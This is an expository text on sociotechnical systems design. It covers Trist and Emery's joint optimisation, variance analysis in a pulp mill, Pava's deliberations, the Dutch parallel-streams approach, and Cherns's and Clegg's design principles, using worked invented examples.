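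Trist explains that one calculation cannot cover both sides because the technical system obeys natural laws, while the people in the social system have purposes of their own. An engineer can specify the speed of a conveyor and correct it if it drifts. The planners of the conventional longwall specified a length of face for each filler, but the fillers made private pacts, left coal behind and took days off. Abbas and Michael reproduce a similar comparison by Fischer and Herrmann (2011), in which people can design a technical system from outside but can only influence a social one, whose members may always challenge the controls. An unexpected event in a machine is a malfunction, whereas a worker who does something unexpected may be improvising to keep the shift running. Neither side can bring coal to the surface without the other, and Trist calls their relationship "a coupling of dissimilars".

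A firm can go wrong by choosing its technology and its work organisation separately. In this invented example, a factory can buy one of two machines and organise the work around it in one of two ways. The figures are good units produced per week.

| | Single-task jobs under a supervisor | Self-managing group |
|---|---|---|
| Fast machine, hard to adjust | 100 | 90 |
| Slower machine, easy to adjust | 80 | 120 |

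Suppose the factory now runs the fast machine with single-task jobs. The engineers try the slower machine with the existing jobs, see output fall from 100 to 80, and reject it. The personnel managers try a self-managing group on the existing machine, see output fall to 90, and reject that too. Both tests are fair, but the factory stays at 100 when it could reach 120, which it can do only by changing the machine and the jobs together. The reason might be that the slower machine needs frequent small adjustments, which a group can make for itself but a single-task worker has to call someone to make. The best combination therefore includes the slower machine. Trist and his colleagues had made the general point in their 1963 book on the Durham mines, writing that the best whole tends to need something less than the best from each part.

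Joint design matters in this example because the effect of the machine depends on the organisation. If a self-managing group added ten units on either machine, the engineers and the personnel managers could choose separately and still find the best pair. The theory therefore rests on the empirical claim that such dependence is common and large enough to matter. A proper test needs results for all four cells of a table like this one. The Durham study cannot establish the claim because both panels had the same equipment, so its results fill only one row. The Haighmoor seam differed from the rest of its pit in both layout and crew, so comparing them fills only two cells on a diagonal.

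A case from the British steel industry comes closer to showing the risk, though without figures. Richard Thomas and Baldwins planned to build the most modern steelworks in Europe and asked the Tavistock researchers to help design new roles to match the equipment. Managers, foremen, operators and shop stewards were to do this together in workshops. The ground turned out to be marshy, construction ran late and over budget, and the workshops never took place. The company hurriedly brought back the old roles and practices for the new plant, and Trist reports severe consequences. The delays and overspending could also have caused some of the trouble.

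### Two ways to make an organisation reliable

Emery's *The Next Thirty Years* (1967) proposed what kind of organisation to look for in the search for a better pair. It argued that any system that has to cope with circumstances its designers did not foresee needs redundancy, or spare capacity. Even a little spare capacity makes a large difference. If each worker is independently absent one day in ten, a task that two people can do is left uncovered one day in a hundred, and a task that three people can do is left uncovered one day in a thousand.

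An organisation can have this spare capacity in two forms. In one, redundancy of parts, it keeps spare people or components, each with one function. A controller must then decide which of them to use at any moment. The controller must also be reliable, so it needs a spare and a further controller, and the hierarchy grows. Because the spares cost money, there is constant pressure to make each part simpler and cheaper. Emery thought ant colonies relied on this principle more than human societies do, and computers more than ant colonies. Trist's example is the unskilled worker in a narrow job, who takes little time to train and is cheap to replace.

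Redundancy of functions means that each part can do several things, as the mouth can breathe, eat and speak. The parts cost more, but they need less control from above because they can switch functions themselves when circumstances change. Emery believed that people do this mainly through shared values. The composite miners are the obvious industrial example.

Suppose a shift has five tasks and six people, each absent 10% of the time, independently of the others. If each person can do only one task, four tasks have one person each and the fifth has two. The chance that all four people on the first four tasks are present is 0.9⁴, or 0.656, and the chance that at least one of the other two is present is 0.99, so the shift can cover all five tasks about 65% of the time. If everyone can do every task, the shift needs any five of the six people. The chance that all six are present is 0.531 and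 the chance that exactly five are present is 0.354, so the shift can cover all five tasks about 89% of the time.

| Crew | All five tasks covered |
|---|---|
| Five specialists, no spare | 59% |
| Five specialists and a spare for one task | 65% |
| Six people who can all do every task | 89% |
| Nine specialists, with four tasks doubled | 86% |
| Ten specialists, with every task doubled | 95% |
| Five specialists and one relief worker who can do every task | 89% |

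A firm that relies on single-skilled workers needs ten people to get better cover than six who can do everything. But the last row shows that one all-round relief worker gives exactly the same cover as training the whole crew, because either crew can do all the tasks as long as no more than one person is missing. The calculation supports having some flexibility, but gives no reason to teach everybody everything. Wider training helps in situations the calculation leaves out, such as a delay that requires several people to change jobs at once, or the relief worker's resignation.

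The calculation also leaves out the cost of training and the higher pay that people with several skills may expect. It treats everyone who knows a task as equally good at it, though a person who does a job one week in five may never become as good as someone who does it every day, and some jobs require so much knowledge that few people have time to learn two of them. Absences are not always independent, since influenza or a bad stretch of roof can keep several people at home at once. Emery conceded that redundancy of functions leaves less tolerance for error in any single response. Trist writes that most self-managing groups let members settle for a narrower range of jobs if they prefer it, and that members' skills need only overlap where they are too complex for everyone to learn them all.

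A skilled group also needs information. Enid Mumford, who applied sociotechnical ideas to computer systems, notes in *Socio-technical Design* that some groups have authority to make decisions but no effective information system to base them on. Such a group may have all the skills it needs and still not know which one the situation requires.

Emery's second argument was about errors. If errors are independent, the total error of a system is the square root of the sum of the squares of its parts' errors. Four workers who each contribute an error of 10 therefore produce a total of 20. Training that cuts each worker's error by 2 brings the total down to 16, while training that cuts one worker's error by 8 brings it down only to 17.4. Emery inferred that improving everyone a little is better than concentrating on a few controllers, and thought this favoured democratic organisation. The argument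 depends on the errors being similar at the start. If one worker has an error of 30 and the others 10 each, the total is 34.6. Cutting each error by 2 reduces it to 31.2, while cutting the largest by 8 reduces it to 28.

Emery preferred redundancy of functions mainly because the world outside the firm was becoming harder to predict. He and Trist called such an environment "turbulent", meaning that changes arise from the whole field in which organisations operate as well as from the moves of competitors. In Emery's example, adding a chemical to Dutch margarine to stop it spattering set off a crisis in the national market. A firm can get by with a fixed set of responses and cheap spare parts only in a stable trade. Emery was not sure that organisations built on redundancy of functions would win in the end, and expected a fairer test within thirty years, once Asia had industrialised.

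### What people need from their work

An engineer who joins a design discussion can say what temperature or tolerance the process requires. If the social side is to have equal weight, somebody has to be able to say what people require. Emery drew up a list in the 1960s, based partly on the experiments that Kurt Lewin had done in Berlin on how people relate to tasks. He took fair pay, job security, safety and the other conditions that unions had fought for as necessary. His six requirements concern the job itself, and in Trist's version a person needs:

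1. work that is reasonably demanding in ways other than sheer endurance, with some variety
2. the chance to learn on the job and to go on learning, neither too much nor too little
3. some area of decision-making to call one's own
4. a degree of support and recognition from others in the workplace
5. a connection between the work and one's life outside it, so that the work has meaning and dignity
6. a sense that the job leads to some desirable future, which need not be promotion.

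The list had some influence, and a 1976 Norwegian law gave workers the right to demand jobs that met it. It is less certain how widely people share these needs. Hackman and Lawler found in 1971 that employees who wanted growth and challenge responded more strongly to jobs of this kind. Among other employees, most of the links between job features and responses ran in the same direction but were weaker. Trist replies that a questionnaire given once is a poor guide, because people who have never had a chance to learn at work soon "forget" that they wanted one. That is believable, but it makes the requirements hard to refute, because any worker who does not ask for variety can be said to have forgotten wanting it. A better test is to ask the same people again after some time in a redesigned job.

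### What would count against the theory

If the theory is right, the best machine for a firm should often depend on how the firm organises its work. Trist adds that the more of the important disturbances in the process a group can control, the better it should perform and the more satisfied its members should be. Crews with several skills should have their greatest advantage where conditions are unstable, as on the two composite panels in Durham, which differed most when the seam got worse. It would count against the theory if machines kept the same ranking however people worked with them, or if firms that bought equipment first and fitted the jobs to it afterwards did as well over several years as similar firms that designed both together.

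Such tests are hard to carry out because "joint optimum" has no agreed measure. Suppose that in the invented factory, the self-managing group on the fast machine gives its jobs the highest rating, 8 out of 10, and produces 90 units, while the group on the slower machine has the highest output, 120 units, but rates its jobs at 6. The theory does not specify how many units a point of satisfaction is worth, so it cannot settle which pair is the joint optimum. Mumford observes that people have interpreted joint optimisation in many ways. Abbas and Michael describe it as equal consideration of the human and technical elements throughout a design, but this is a standard for the procedure, and a project could meet it and still turn out badly. Without a measure, supporters can explain any failure by saying that the firm never truly optimised both sides. A firm can avoid this circular reasoning by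 deciding before it starts which results it will count and how it will weigh them.

Another objection is that designing both sides together in advance might seem pointless if self-managing groups then change the technology themselves. According to Trist, these groups learn to set their own machines and take over some of the maintenance, so a design that experts optimised at the outset could soon be out of date. The experts may also have done less joint optimisation than the term suggests. Babüroğlu, in *Tracking the Development of the Emery-Trist Systems Paradigm* (1992), finds that sociotechnical design gave much more attention to social and psychological matters than to technical ones, with a few exceptions such as Volvo's plants at Kalmar and Uddevalla.

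But a group can change only the technology that it has the authority, knowledge and money to change. The composite crew in Durham used the same cutting equipment as its neighbours and did well by reorganising the work around it. In the invented factory, a self-managing group that starts on the fast machine produces 90 units, and its managers may well disband it before it can ask for the slower one. Boxer's point about boundaries also applies, because where management sets the limits of a group's task, the choice of major equipment usually lies outside them. The Tavistock Institute still holds that the social and technical elements "must be jointly designed and optimised".

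The objection is therefore strongest for tools that workers can easily alter while using them. The workers can then keep searching for the best combination themselves, which changes who does the optimising but hardly makes the aim obsolete. The objection is weakest for expensive, long-lived equipment, such as a steelworks, where somebody has to think about the jobs before there is a crew to consult.

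## Finding and reducing the disturbances a group must control

People who plan the jobs for a new plant need to know what problems its crew will face. Engineers can show how the process should run, but much of the skill in a job lies in handling a process that is running badly. Sociotechnical designers call a deviation a variance if it affects output, quality or cost and somebody has to correct it. In the Durham pits, the coal that fillers left behind was a variance, and so was a badly laid conveyor. Trist's team had identified such variances over years of fieldwork. For the industrial democracy programme in Norway, the researchers needed a quicker procedure that people in a factory could use themselves.

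### Nine steps from a Norwegian paper mill

The procedure came out of the programme's second field experiment, at the Hunsfoss paper and pulp mill in Vennesla, near Kristiansand. The experiment ran from 1964 to 1967, according to Engelstad, who supervised it (*Socio-technical approach to problems of process control*, 1969). Emery set up the first "action group" of workers, technicians and supervisors to diagnose what was going wrong in their own department.

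Trist gives the method in nine steps:

1. Scan the main technical and social features of the department or plant.
2. Identify the unit operations, the points at which the material changes state, whether people or machines do the work.
3. Find the key variances and how they affect one another.
4. Draw up a table showing how far the department's workers, supervisors and managers control each key variance, and which variances come in from outside or go out.
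5. Ask the people in the department how they see their roles, what other roles might be possible and what stands in the way.
6. Examine the neighbouring systems, starting with maintenance and other support.
7. Examine the systems that supply the department and those that use its product.
8. Consider how management's policies and plans affect the department and its neighbours.
9. Prepare design proposals for the department, its neighbours or both, going back to earlier steps whenever necessary.

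A variance is "key" if it significantly affects both the quantity or quality of production and either operating costs or social costs, such as strain on the workers.

Van Eijnatten (1998), in the *Handbook of Work and Organizational Psychology*, lists a ten-step version that begins by identifying the criteria for success, which the idea of joint optimisation does not specify.

The pulp department's new organisation worked well in 1966. Early the next year a crisis in the paper industry changed the managers' priorities, and the project stalled until the employees revived it in the 1970s. Van Eijnatten thinks the project had only really got going once the researchers stepped back and senior managers committed themselves to it. The method spread more widely than the experiment. Shell used it to train departmental managers in Britain, and Louis Davis, an American who had worked on the Norwegian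 programme, taught it in a short course at the University of California, Los Angeles.

### A variance matrix for a pulp mill

A simplified, invented pulp mill illustrates what steps 3 and 4 produce. The mill has four unit operations. A chipper cuts logs into chips. A pressure vessel called a digester cooks the chips in a chemical liquor, which dissolves the lignin that binds the wood fibres. Washers rinse out the used chemicals, and a bleach plant whitens the pulp before it goes to a paper mill. Moving pulp between tanks is not a unit operation, because it does not change the pulp.

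The analysts list the variances in the order of the process and mark which ones can cause or worsen others. A real list would be much longer, and the analysts would keep only the key variances. In this matrix, a cross means the variance numbered at the top of the column can affect the one named in the row.

| Variance | Arises in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chips too wet | Chipping | | | | | |
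| 2. Chips uneven in size | Chipping | | | | | |
| 3. Liquor too weak | Cooking | × | | | | |
| 4. Pulp undercooked | Cooking | | × | × | | |
| 5. Chemicals left in pulp | Washing | | | | | |
| 6. Pulp too dark | Bleaching | | | | × | × |

Dark pulp, in the last row, can be traced back through the earlier rows. It may result from undercooking, which may come from weak liquor, and water in wet chips may have diluted that liquor. A bleach operator who sees only dark pulp would have no reason to think of the wood yard. The control table then adds what people do about each variance.

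| Key variance | Who notices it | Who corrects it | Where it is exported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chips too wet | Digester operator, when the liquor thins | Nobody at the chipper | Cooking |
| 2. Chips uneven in size | Washer operator, who finds uncooked lumps | Maintenance fitter, when someone asks for new knives | Cooking |
| 3. Liquor too weak | Digester operator | Digester operator | Nowhere, if caught in time |
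| 4. Pulp undercooked | Laboratory, after cooking | Bleach operator, with extra chemicals | Bleaching |
| 5. Chemicals left in pulp | Bleach operator | Bleach operator, with extra chemicals | Bleaching |
| 6. Pulp too dark | Laboratory or paper mill | Supervisor, who orders more bleaching or sells the pulp as a lower grade | Paper mill |

Weak liquor is the only disturbance that the same person causes and corrects. The bleach operator spends money on chemicals to fix faults that other people caused and may never hear about. Made work on the conventional longwall in coal mining arose in the same way.

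Delays make disturbances harder to control. INFORMS News (2005) describes a real bleaching process in which operators get some measurements only every 30 minutes, and one operator's choice of chemicals may take effect late in the next operator's shift. The article is about OptCab, software that calculates how much chemical to add at each step for the incoming pulp. Such software could save a good deal of chemical, but it takes the pulp's condition as given. An analyst using the nine-step method would also ask why the pulp arrived in that condition.

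The remaining steps look for the reasons. In the invented mill, the digester operator may say in step 5 that brightness is the bleach plant's responsibility. The maintenance department may change the chipper's knives on a fixed date regardless of the state of the chips (step 6), and the wood supplier may leave logs out in the rain (step 7). In step 8 the analysts might discover that management pays the cooking crew by the ton, which rewards them for hurrying. The proposals in step 9 could then include a moisture meter at the chipper, a quick test the digester operator can do on the spot, one group to run cooking, washing and bleaching, and a bonus for good pulp instead of tons cooked. These proposals cover equipment, jobs and pay, as joint optimisation requires.

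### Why a group should control its own variances

If Trist is right that controlling variances improves performance, groups should have an advantage, because a group can usually control more of the key variances than the same people could if each worked alone under an outside supervisor. In the matrix, each of the five crosses marks a link between two variances. If each of the four operations has its own operator, only the link from weak liquor to undercooked pulp falls within one person's job. The other four links are between different people's jobs, so a supervisor has to notice them and get two people to act. A group that runs cooking, washing and bleaching covers three of the links, and all five if it also runs the chipper.

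Control at source lets workers correct faults sooner. If the digester turns out ten tons an hour and its operator finds and corrects a fault within half an hour, about five tons are affected. If the news has to go through the laboratory and a supervisor and takes three hours, about thirty tons are affected. Control at source also helps people learn, since those who see the results of their own adjustments can improve them. Albert Cherns later included it among his general design principles.

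A group gains from this only if it has the skill, information and authority to act. Some variances, such as rain on the logs, are beyond the control of any group in the mill. The group can only ask the supplier to cover the logs, or ask a manager to make the request.

The nine steps look beyond the department because work teams also need support from the wider organisation. Trist's research centre in Pennsylvania studied a very large organisation where 90 work teams had existed at some time over ten years, and found that two remained. Layoffs in the recession of the 1970s had broken up some teams. Others faded when the manager who had started them left, even if they had done well economically, because the wider organisation did not support them.

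### Office work and the deliberation

The matrix needs a process that runs in one direction, with operations that stay the same from day to day. Trist writes that the original model suited continuous process industries and that a variant for offices followed. Calvin Pava, who had studied under him at the University of Pennsylvania, thought a variant was not enough for work such as research, management or product design. According to *Calvin Pava* (Austrom and Ordowich, 2018), he reasoned that such work has no fixed chain of steps, its inputs and outputs are hard to define, and different people take part as circumstances change. Influence also runs in both directions. A sales forecast can change a product's design, and the new design can change the forecast, so no operation comes first, as a triangular matrix requires.

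In *Managing New Office Technology* (1983), Pava proposed a different unit of analysis, the deliberation. He defined deliberations as "reflective and communicative behaviors concerning a particular topic", by which people make an unclear problem clearer. A deliberation has a topic, a set of participants and one or more forums, which may be formal meetings or chats in a corridor. It may last for months and span many meetings and decisions. For example, a software firm's deliberation about whether to delay a release could run through a weekly meeting, several email threads and a customer's complaint.

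Analysts using Pava's method first map the main deliberations by interviewing people and following complex documents through the organisation. For each major topic, they record who takes part, what information each person contributes or uses, and which errors and information gaps recur. These errors and gaps take the place of key variances.

The social analysis looks at what each participant values and where they must make trade-offs. In the software firm, the engineers want fewer faults, the sales staff want to keep a promised date and the support staff want fewer angry calls. Pava called the alliance that must settle such a trade-off a discretionary coalition. Its members do not become interchangeable like the composite miners, because an engineer cannot easily learn to do a lawyer's job. They need not share a goal, and Pava expected them to argue, but they do need to understand one another's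 positions well enough to make a sensible trade-off.

Ronald Purser later studied a large company's research and development department and traced delays to missing information, too little time for decisions and poor records of earlier projects. He and his colleagues then grouped the obstacles into four kinds: people lack a common frame of reference, they do not share what they know, they do not know enough, or they fail to use what they know. An analyst can use this list to decide what to look for, much as an analyst in a mill uses a list of unit operations.

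The evidence that the method improves results is thin. Austrom and Ordowich describe a fast-growing maker of microcomputer devices whose managers doubted that a planned computer system would give customers good enough support. A design team reorganised the support unit into six regional teams, with some cross-training and higher pay for extra skills. A year later, customer satisfaction had risen significantly, and the teams had scored unexpectedly well on measures they had helped to set. The case had no comparison group, and the new computer system and the new organisation might each have helped. The new structure also looks more like six ordinary work teams than a set of shifting coalitions.

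Pava's unit, the deliberation, is also hard to define. Austrom and Ordowich count a flash of insight in the shower as part of one, which makes it hard to say where a deliberation ends. They suggest that few people took up the method partly because it lacked specific tools and templates. Pava had little time to supply them, since he fell ill in 1986 and died in 1992, aged 39.

### The Dutch school's objection

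The six regional teams in Pava's case could work largely independently because each served its own customers. Ulbo de Sitter and other researchers and consultants in the Netherlands made this kind of independence the starting point of design. Their approach goes by several names, including modern or Lowlands sociotechnical design and Integral Organizational Renewal.

It grew out of disappointment with how slowly new forms of work spread. In the 1970s the electronics company Philips had more than 50 experimental sites, but other plants and firms copied them slowly or not at all. *From Complex Organizations with Simple Jobs to Simple Organizations with Complex Jobs* (De Sitter, den Hertog and Dankbaar, 1997) gives two reasons. Outside experts had imposed standard solutions on local problems, and the experimental groups had little room to manage themselves because the product's design, the production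 technology, the accounting system and the division between line and staff had already fixed most of what mattered. The paper argues that job experiments that leave these things unchanged do not last.

They made the same complaint about the nine steps. As Van Eijnatten reports it, a table of disturbances and the people who control them describes how the existing production system works, so it can't guide the design of one with a different structure. In the invented mill, the matrix can show that cooking faults end up in the bleach plant, but not whether the mill should make all its grades of pulp on one line. The criticism is a little harsh, since step 9 allows any proposal, including a new layout. But people who have spent weeks listing the present faults tend to propose ways of controlling them, though a new layout might have prevented many of them.

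De Sitter and colleagues also reject the division into a social and a technical system. They argue that a planning or maintenance function always involves both people and tools, and that a designer who separates the two loses sight of how they work together. Optimising the two systems then means adding up the pluses and minuses of partial designs. This is a fair criticism of some practice, but it is less damaging to the basic idea, since Emery and Trist had also insisted that neither system could produce anything alone.

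### Production structure and control structure

The Dutch designers distinguish between doing the work and controlling it. The **production structure** is the way an organisation groups and connects the tasks that carry out its orders. The **control structure** is the way it allocates and connects the tasks of checking, judging and deciding what to do. De Sitter and colleagues describe both with seven features, each of which tends to make an organisation more complex as it increases:

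1. how far every type of order passes through the same departments
2. how far preparing, supporting and making are separate
3. how finely the organisation divides the making itself
4. how far the people who do the work are separate from those who control it
5. how far different specialists control quality, maintenance, planning and so on
6. how many levels of control there are
7. how far noticing a problem, judging it and choosing a response belong to different people or machines.

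The first three describe the production structure and the other four the control structure.

The Dutch school measures success by controllability, which depends on the ratio between an organisation's opportunities to vary its process and the variation that its circumstances demand. Suppose a team meets twelve kinds of disturbance a month and can deal with six, a ratio of one half. Training that lets it deal with nine raises the ratio to three quarters. A new layout in which only those six reach the team raises it to one without any training. Classical sociotechnical design mostly raised the ratio by giving groups more skills and authority (redundancy of functions), whereas the Dutch school first reduces the disturbances that reach them.

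The main way to reduce disturbances is to divide production into **parallel streams**, independent flows that each handle one family of similar orders from start to finish. If a stream is too big for one group, the designers divide it into **segments**, clusters of operations that depend heavily on one another and have as few connections as possible with the next cluster. Each segment can then become the whole task of a group.

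For example, an engineering works has four departments, for cutting, drilling, welding and assembly, and makes four families of products that each pass through all four. A change in cutting can cause trouble in drilling, welding or assembly, so any two departments may have to coordinate over any family. With six pairs of departments and four families, there are 24 links, and managers and planners have to look after them all because each one crosses a departmental boundary. With eight departments there would be 112 links.

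Now suppose the works forms four streams, each with its own cutting, drilling, welding and assembly for one family. Each stream has six pairs of operations to coordinate, so the total is still 24. But each pair now falls within a single team, whose members can see one another's work and have only six pairs to think about.

Giving each family its own machines also eliminates the delays caused by families competing for the same machines. In the old layout, the four families shared machines, so an urgent order in one family could delay any of the others in every department.

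Designers therefore design the production structure first, working from the top down through streams, segments and jobs. They choose process equipment only after they know which stream it will serve, the reverse of the technological imperative. Then they design the control structure from the bottom up. They give each decision to a single workstation if it can be made there, otherwise to the group, and pass upwards only the decisions the group cannot make. A self-managing team in a tobacco factory, for instance, gathers its own quality data, diagnoses problems and decides whether to intervene or call for help.

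De Sitter and colleagues say that redesigning the production structure solves up to 80% of the control problems that come from complexity and interference. They base this figure on experience and give no data, so it is best treated as a consultant's rule of thumb. They think many firms spend heavily on information technology with disappointing results because they build new control systems without first simplifying the production structure.

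### Results and costs of parallel streams

By 1997 more than 50 Dutch firms and public bodies had carried out major projects of this kind, typically over two to four years. Employees took courses in the design method and then worked on the redesign themselves, which was the school's answer to the complaint about outside experts. The insurer Nationale-Nederlanden had organised its general insurance by product, such as fire, motor and travel, and changed to regional teams that handled every product for their own group of insurance agents. St Antonius Vesselheads, a manufacturer with 140 employees, replaced departments for welding, machining and other processes with three units, each for one family of products. It kept one shared department for preparing the metal plate, finishing and shipping.

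De Sitter and colleagues list seven projects, and report higher productivity in five of them, shorter delivery or production times in four and less stock in three. Advocates of the method selected these successes, and other things were changing too. The silversmith Zilverstad, for example, raised its turnover by 15% while the Dutch industry's fell by 15%. But the firm had already begun to grow by switching to customised products in small batches and selling more in Germany. That strategy had disrupted its workshop, and the redesign was meant to restore order. The redesign may well have made the growth manageable, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. De Sitter and colleagues themselves say that the spread of their method does not prove it valid, and that most Dutch firms were choosing other approaches.

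The most obvious cost of separate streams is duplicated equipment. If each of the four families in the engineering works needs a drilling machine for 60% of the week, a shared department needs 2.4 machines and can manage with three. Four streams need four machines, each idle for 40% of the week. A breakdown also does more harm, because it stops a stream that has only one drill, while a department with three can carry on with two. If customers suddenly want more of one family, its stream is overloaded while the others wait for work. The firm has to weigh these losses against shorter queues and less planning, and the choice depends heavily on the price of the machine.

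Specialists also lose colleagues in their own trade. A driller who moves from a department of three into a mixed team no longer has other drillers to learn from and keep up with the trade alongside. Nationale-Nederlanden recognised this risk and introduced "knowledge management" to preserve expertise in each type of insurance. Staff departments stand to lose work and influence when planning and quality control move into the teams. De Sitter and colleagues write that when projects broke down for lack of trust, the obstacles usually came from these departments rather than from top managers or shop-floor workers.

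*Dutch Socio technical systems theory* (Gough and MacIntosh, 2003) describes a Philips semiconductor plant that Haak evaluated in 1994. The company did not invest enough to give every group its own equipment, so some groups shared machines and sometimes people. Some groups took over all of their planning and others only part of it, and pay still depended on age and seniority. The groups that came closest to the Dutch model were generally stable and had stable technical processes. This complicates Trist's claim about control and performance, because a smooth process makes self-management easier and would probably give good results under a supervisor too. A fair test would compare groups that face similar disturbances but have different amounts of control.

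Van der Zwaan and Molleman, as summarised by Gough and MacIntosh, doubt that the Dutch design's whole-task groups suit mass production on tightly linked lines without buffers, where each worker depends on the next from minute to minute. They also think such groups are unsuitable for large, complex projects, in which each expert already controls a whole task.

New machinery can also undo the design. Molleman and Slomp followed a Dutch plant over fifteen years as it changed from functional departments to parallel streams. In the mid-1990s the plant bought machining centres that each did several operations. They were so expensive that the plant cut the number of teams and switched to two shifts to keep the machines in use, and training took so long that workers could not easily rotate between them. The teams survived in a modified form, and workers who stayed on one machine still reported using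 their skills fully and being satisfied with their jobs.

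## The design principles of Cherns and Clegg

The Norwegian nine steps and the Dutch design sequence give designers an order of work. In 1976, Albert Cherns, a British social scientist associated with the Tavistock Institute, instead published nine principles in the journal *Human Relations*. They describe a good design briefly enough for a manager or programmer to keep in mind without doing the full analysis. *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD* describes the principles as a distillation of what Trist, Emery and other Tavistock researchers had written.

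### Cherns's nine principles

Cherns's first principle, *compatibility*, is that a firm should design a workplace in the same way it wants the workplace to run. A manager who wants people to make decisions together should not design their jobs without them. West Germany's programme to humanise work in the 1970s had this problem. It promoted group work and autonomy, but trade unions and works councils handled the reforms. Mumford reports in *Socio-technical Design* that sociotechnical consultants abroad criticised the programme for leaving shop-floor workers out of the discussion.

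*Minimal critical specification* means stating clearly what is essential about how people work and specifying nothing more. On a hospital ward, the essentials might be that every patient gets the right drug within an hour of the due time and that two nurses check the most dangerous drugs. The nurses can decide among themselves who does the round and in what order.

Cherns called his next principle the *sociotechnical criterion*. It holds that if designers cannot eliminate a variance, the people who first meet it should correct it, which is also the idea behind the variance matrix. In a clothing factory, for example, machinists should check their own seams, because a badly set needle can spoil a pile of shirts before an inspector at the end of the line notices.

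*Multifunctionality*, Emery's redundancy of functions, means that members of a group have more skills than a normal day requires. Check-in staff at a small airport who have also learned to load baggage can move to whichever job is falling behind.

*Boundary location* concerns where one group's work stops and another's begins. Designers should put the boundary at a natural break in the process, such as a change of technology or a gap in time, but not where it would stop people sharing what they know. New equipment can change where the boundary should be. Davis, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging socio-technical systems to tackle grand challenges*, describe brain tumour surgery in which the surgeon now has to consult a neuropathologist, a specialist in diseased brain tissue, during the operation. A boundary between the operating theatre and the laboratory may do little harm when the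 laboratory's report can wait, but it gets in the way when the surgeon needs an answer before cutting further.

According to the principle of *information flow*, information should go first to the people who will act on it. The Coal Board's FIDO system instead reported the progress of a coal face to managers on the surface. Mumford notes that bureaucratic firms generally collect figures on a group's efficiency for management, although the group should see them first.

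*Support congruence* means that pay, training and managers' conduct should reinforce the behaviour the design depends on. The Philips semiconductor plant that Haak evaluated fell short of this because it organised work in groups but still paid people by age and seniority.

Under Cherns's principle of *design and human values*, one aim of design is to give people good jobs. He judged jobs by Emery's six requirements, which include reasonable demands and a desirable future. A building firm that buys a robot to drive long screws might spare its workers a lot of strain but still not meet these requirements if the only job left is refilling the robot.

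The last principle is *incompletion*. Design never ends, because each new arrangement creates conditions that call for further changes. Davis, Hughes and colleagues worked with a British police organisation of more than 8,000 employees. New digital tools kept arriving there, and it was unclear when, or whether, the transformation would be complete. User groups and networks of colleagues helped staff keep up and notice what they needed next.

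Psych Safety's summary, *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design*, observes that Cherns argued for moving control and information towards the front line because it made work more efficient and reliable, not on moral grounds. But Mumford gives the movement's two main objectives as humane jobs and democracy at work. When money is short, a manager who accepted self-management for its efficiency has no reason to keep it once a cheaper design appears, while one who accepted it on moral grounds may be willing to pay something to keep it. Cherns's list does not resolve this, because it includes human values among its nine principles but has no rule for when they conflict with the others.

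### The 1987 revision

Cherns revised the list in a second *Human Relations* article in 1987. He added a principle of *power and authority*, under which people responsible for a result should be able to command the equipment, materials and other resources they need, and should answer for using them economically. Under the 1976 list, a maintenance group might know that a pump was failing and have the skill to repair it, but still have to wait three days for a manager to approve a new seal.

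His other addition, *transitional organisation*, is the principle that the changeover itself must be designed. While a firm moves from one design to another, it has to run parts of both and support the people planning the change, which makes the temporary organisation more complicated than either the old or the new one. A warehouse introducing new stock software, for example, may have to keep two sets of records for a month, and needs to decide in advance who will reconcile them and who will do that person's normal job.

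The revised list had ten principles, since human values no longer had an entry of their own.

### Clegg's nineteen principles

Cherns's principles came mostly from factories and mines. Chris Clegg, a British psychologist who later founded the Socio-Technical Centre at the University of Leeds, extended them to information technology and newer management practices in *Sociotechnical Principles for System Design* (2000). He sorted 19 principles into three groups. The meta-principles describe a general outlook on design, the content principles describe the system designers should aim for, and the process principles describe how they should design it.

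The table uses the names that McKay, Davis and colleagues (2020) give Clegg's principles when applying them in *Designing Socio-Technical Systems*. The matches with Cherns's principles are approximate.

| Clegg's principle | What it means for a designer | Nearest in Cherns |
|---|---|---|
| **General outlook** | | |
| 1. Design is systemic | Expect a change in one part to affect the others | |
| 2. Values and mindsets are central to design | Bring assumptions about people and technology into the open | Human values |
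| 3. Design involves making choices | Compare real alternatives | |
| 4. Design should reflect the needs of the business, its users and their managers | Find out what each group needs before choosing | Human values, in part |
| 5. Design is an extended social process | Expect people to go on designing after the launch | Incompletion |
| 6. Design is socially shaped | Notice how fashion, custom and outside pressure affect choices | |
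| 7. Design is contingent | Look for what suits the circumstances, since no one solution is always best | |
| **Content of the design** | | |
| 8. Core processes should be integrated | Avoid splitting one process among several departments | Boundary location |
| 9. Design entails multiple task allocations between and among humans and machines | Decide deliberately who or what does each task | |
| 10. System components should be congruent | Make pay, training, information and equipment fit one another | Support congruence |
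| 11. Systems should be simple in design and make problems visible | Let people understand the system and see when it goes wrong | |
| 12. Problems should be controlled at source | Let those who meet a problem solve it | Sociotechnical criterion |
| 13. The means of undertaking tasks should be flexibly specified | Set the goals and leave people room in how they reach them | Minimal critical specification |
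| **Process of designing** | | |
| 14. Design practice is itself a sociotechnical system | Organise the design team as carefully as the workplace | Compatibility |
| 15. Systems and their design should be owned by their managers and users | Give them a real say over the system and its changes | Compatibility, in part |
| 16. Evaluation is an essential aspect of design | Check results against agreed goals, and revise | Incompletion |
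| 17. Design involves multidisciplinary education | Help specialists to learn from one another | |
| 18. Resources and support are required for design | Budget time, money and tools for the design work | Transitional organisation |
| 19. System design involves political process | Find out who gains and who loses | |

The table has no separate entries for multifunctionality and information flow, although a designer would have to consider both when dividing up tasks or trying to control problems at their source. Half of the empty cells in the last column fall under general outlook. Cherns concentrated on the workplace, while Clegg gave more attention to the designers, their assumptions and the people around them.

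### What Clegg added

Cherns did not have a separate principle for dividing tasks between people and machines. Clegg made this division an explicit decision, which designers have to make together with the division of work among people. McKay and colleagues describe three ways of making it. Designers can assign each task to whichever does it better, a person or a machine, usually once and for all. They can automate as much as possible and leave people the rest. Or they can share tasks so that work can move between people and machines as circumstances change.

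Suppose a hotel introduces check-in software. Under the "left-over" approach, the receptionists deal only with lost bookings, rejected cards and angry guests. Nobody has planned this as a job, and it may be unpleasant. Under the complementary approach, the software does most routine check-ins, but a receptionist can take over at any point and handles enough ordinary guests to know the system well. McKay and colleagues point out that airlines face the same question with automatic take-off and landing, because pilots who seldom fly by hand may be unable to step in when the equipment fails. Keeping people in practice usually makes ordinary days less efficient, so the approach makes most sense where failures are expensive or dangerous.

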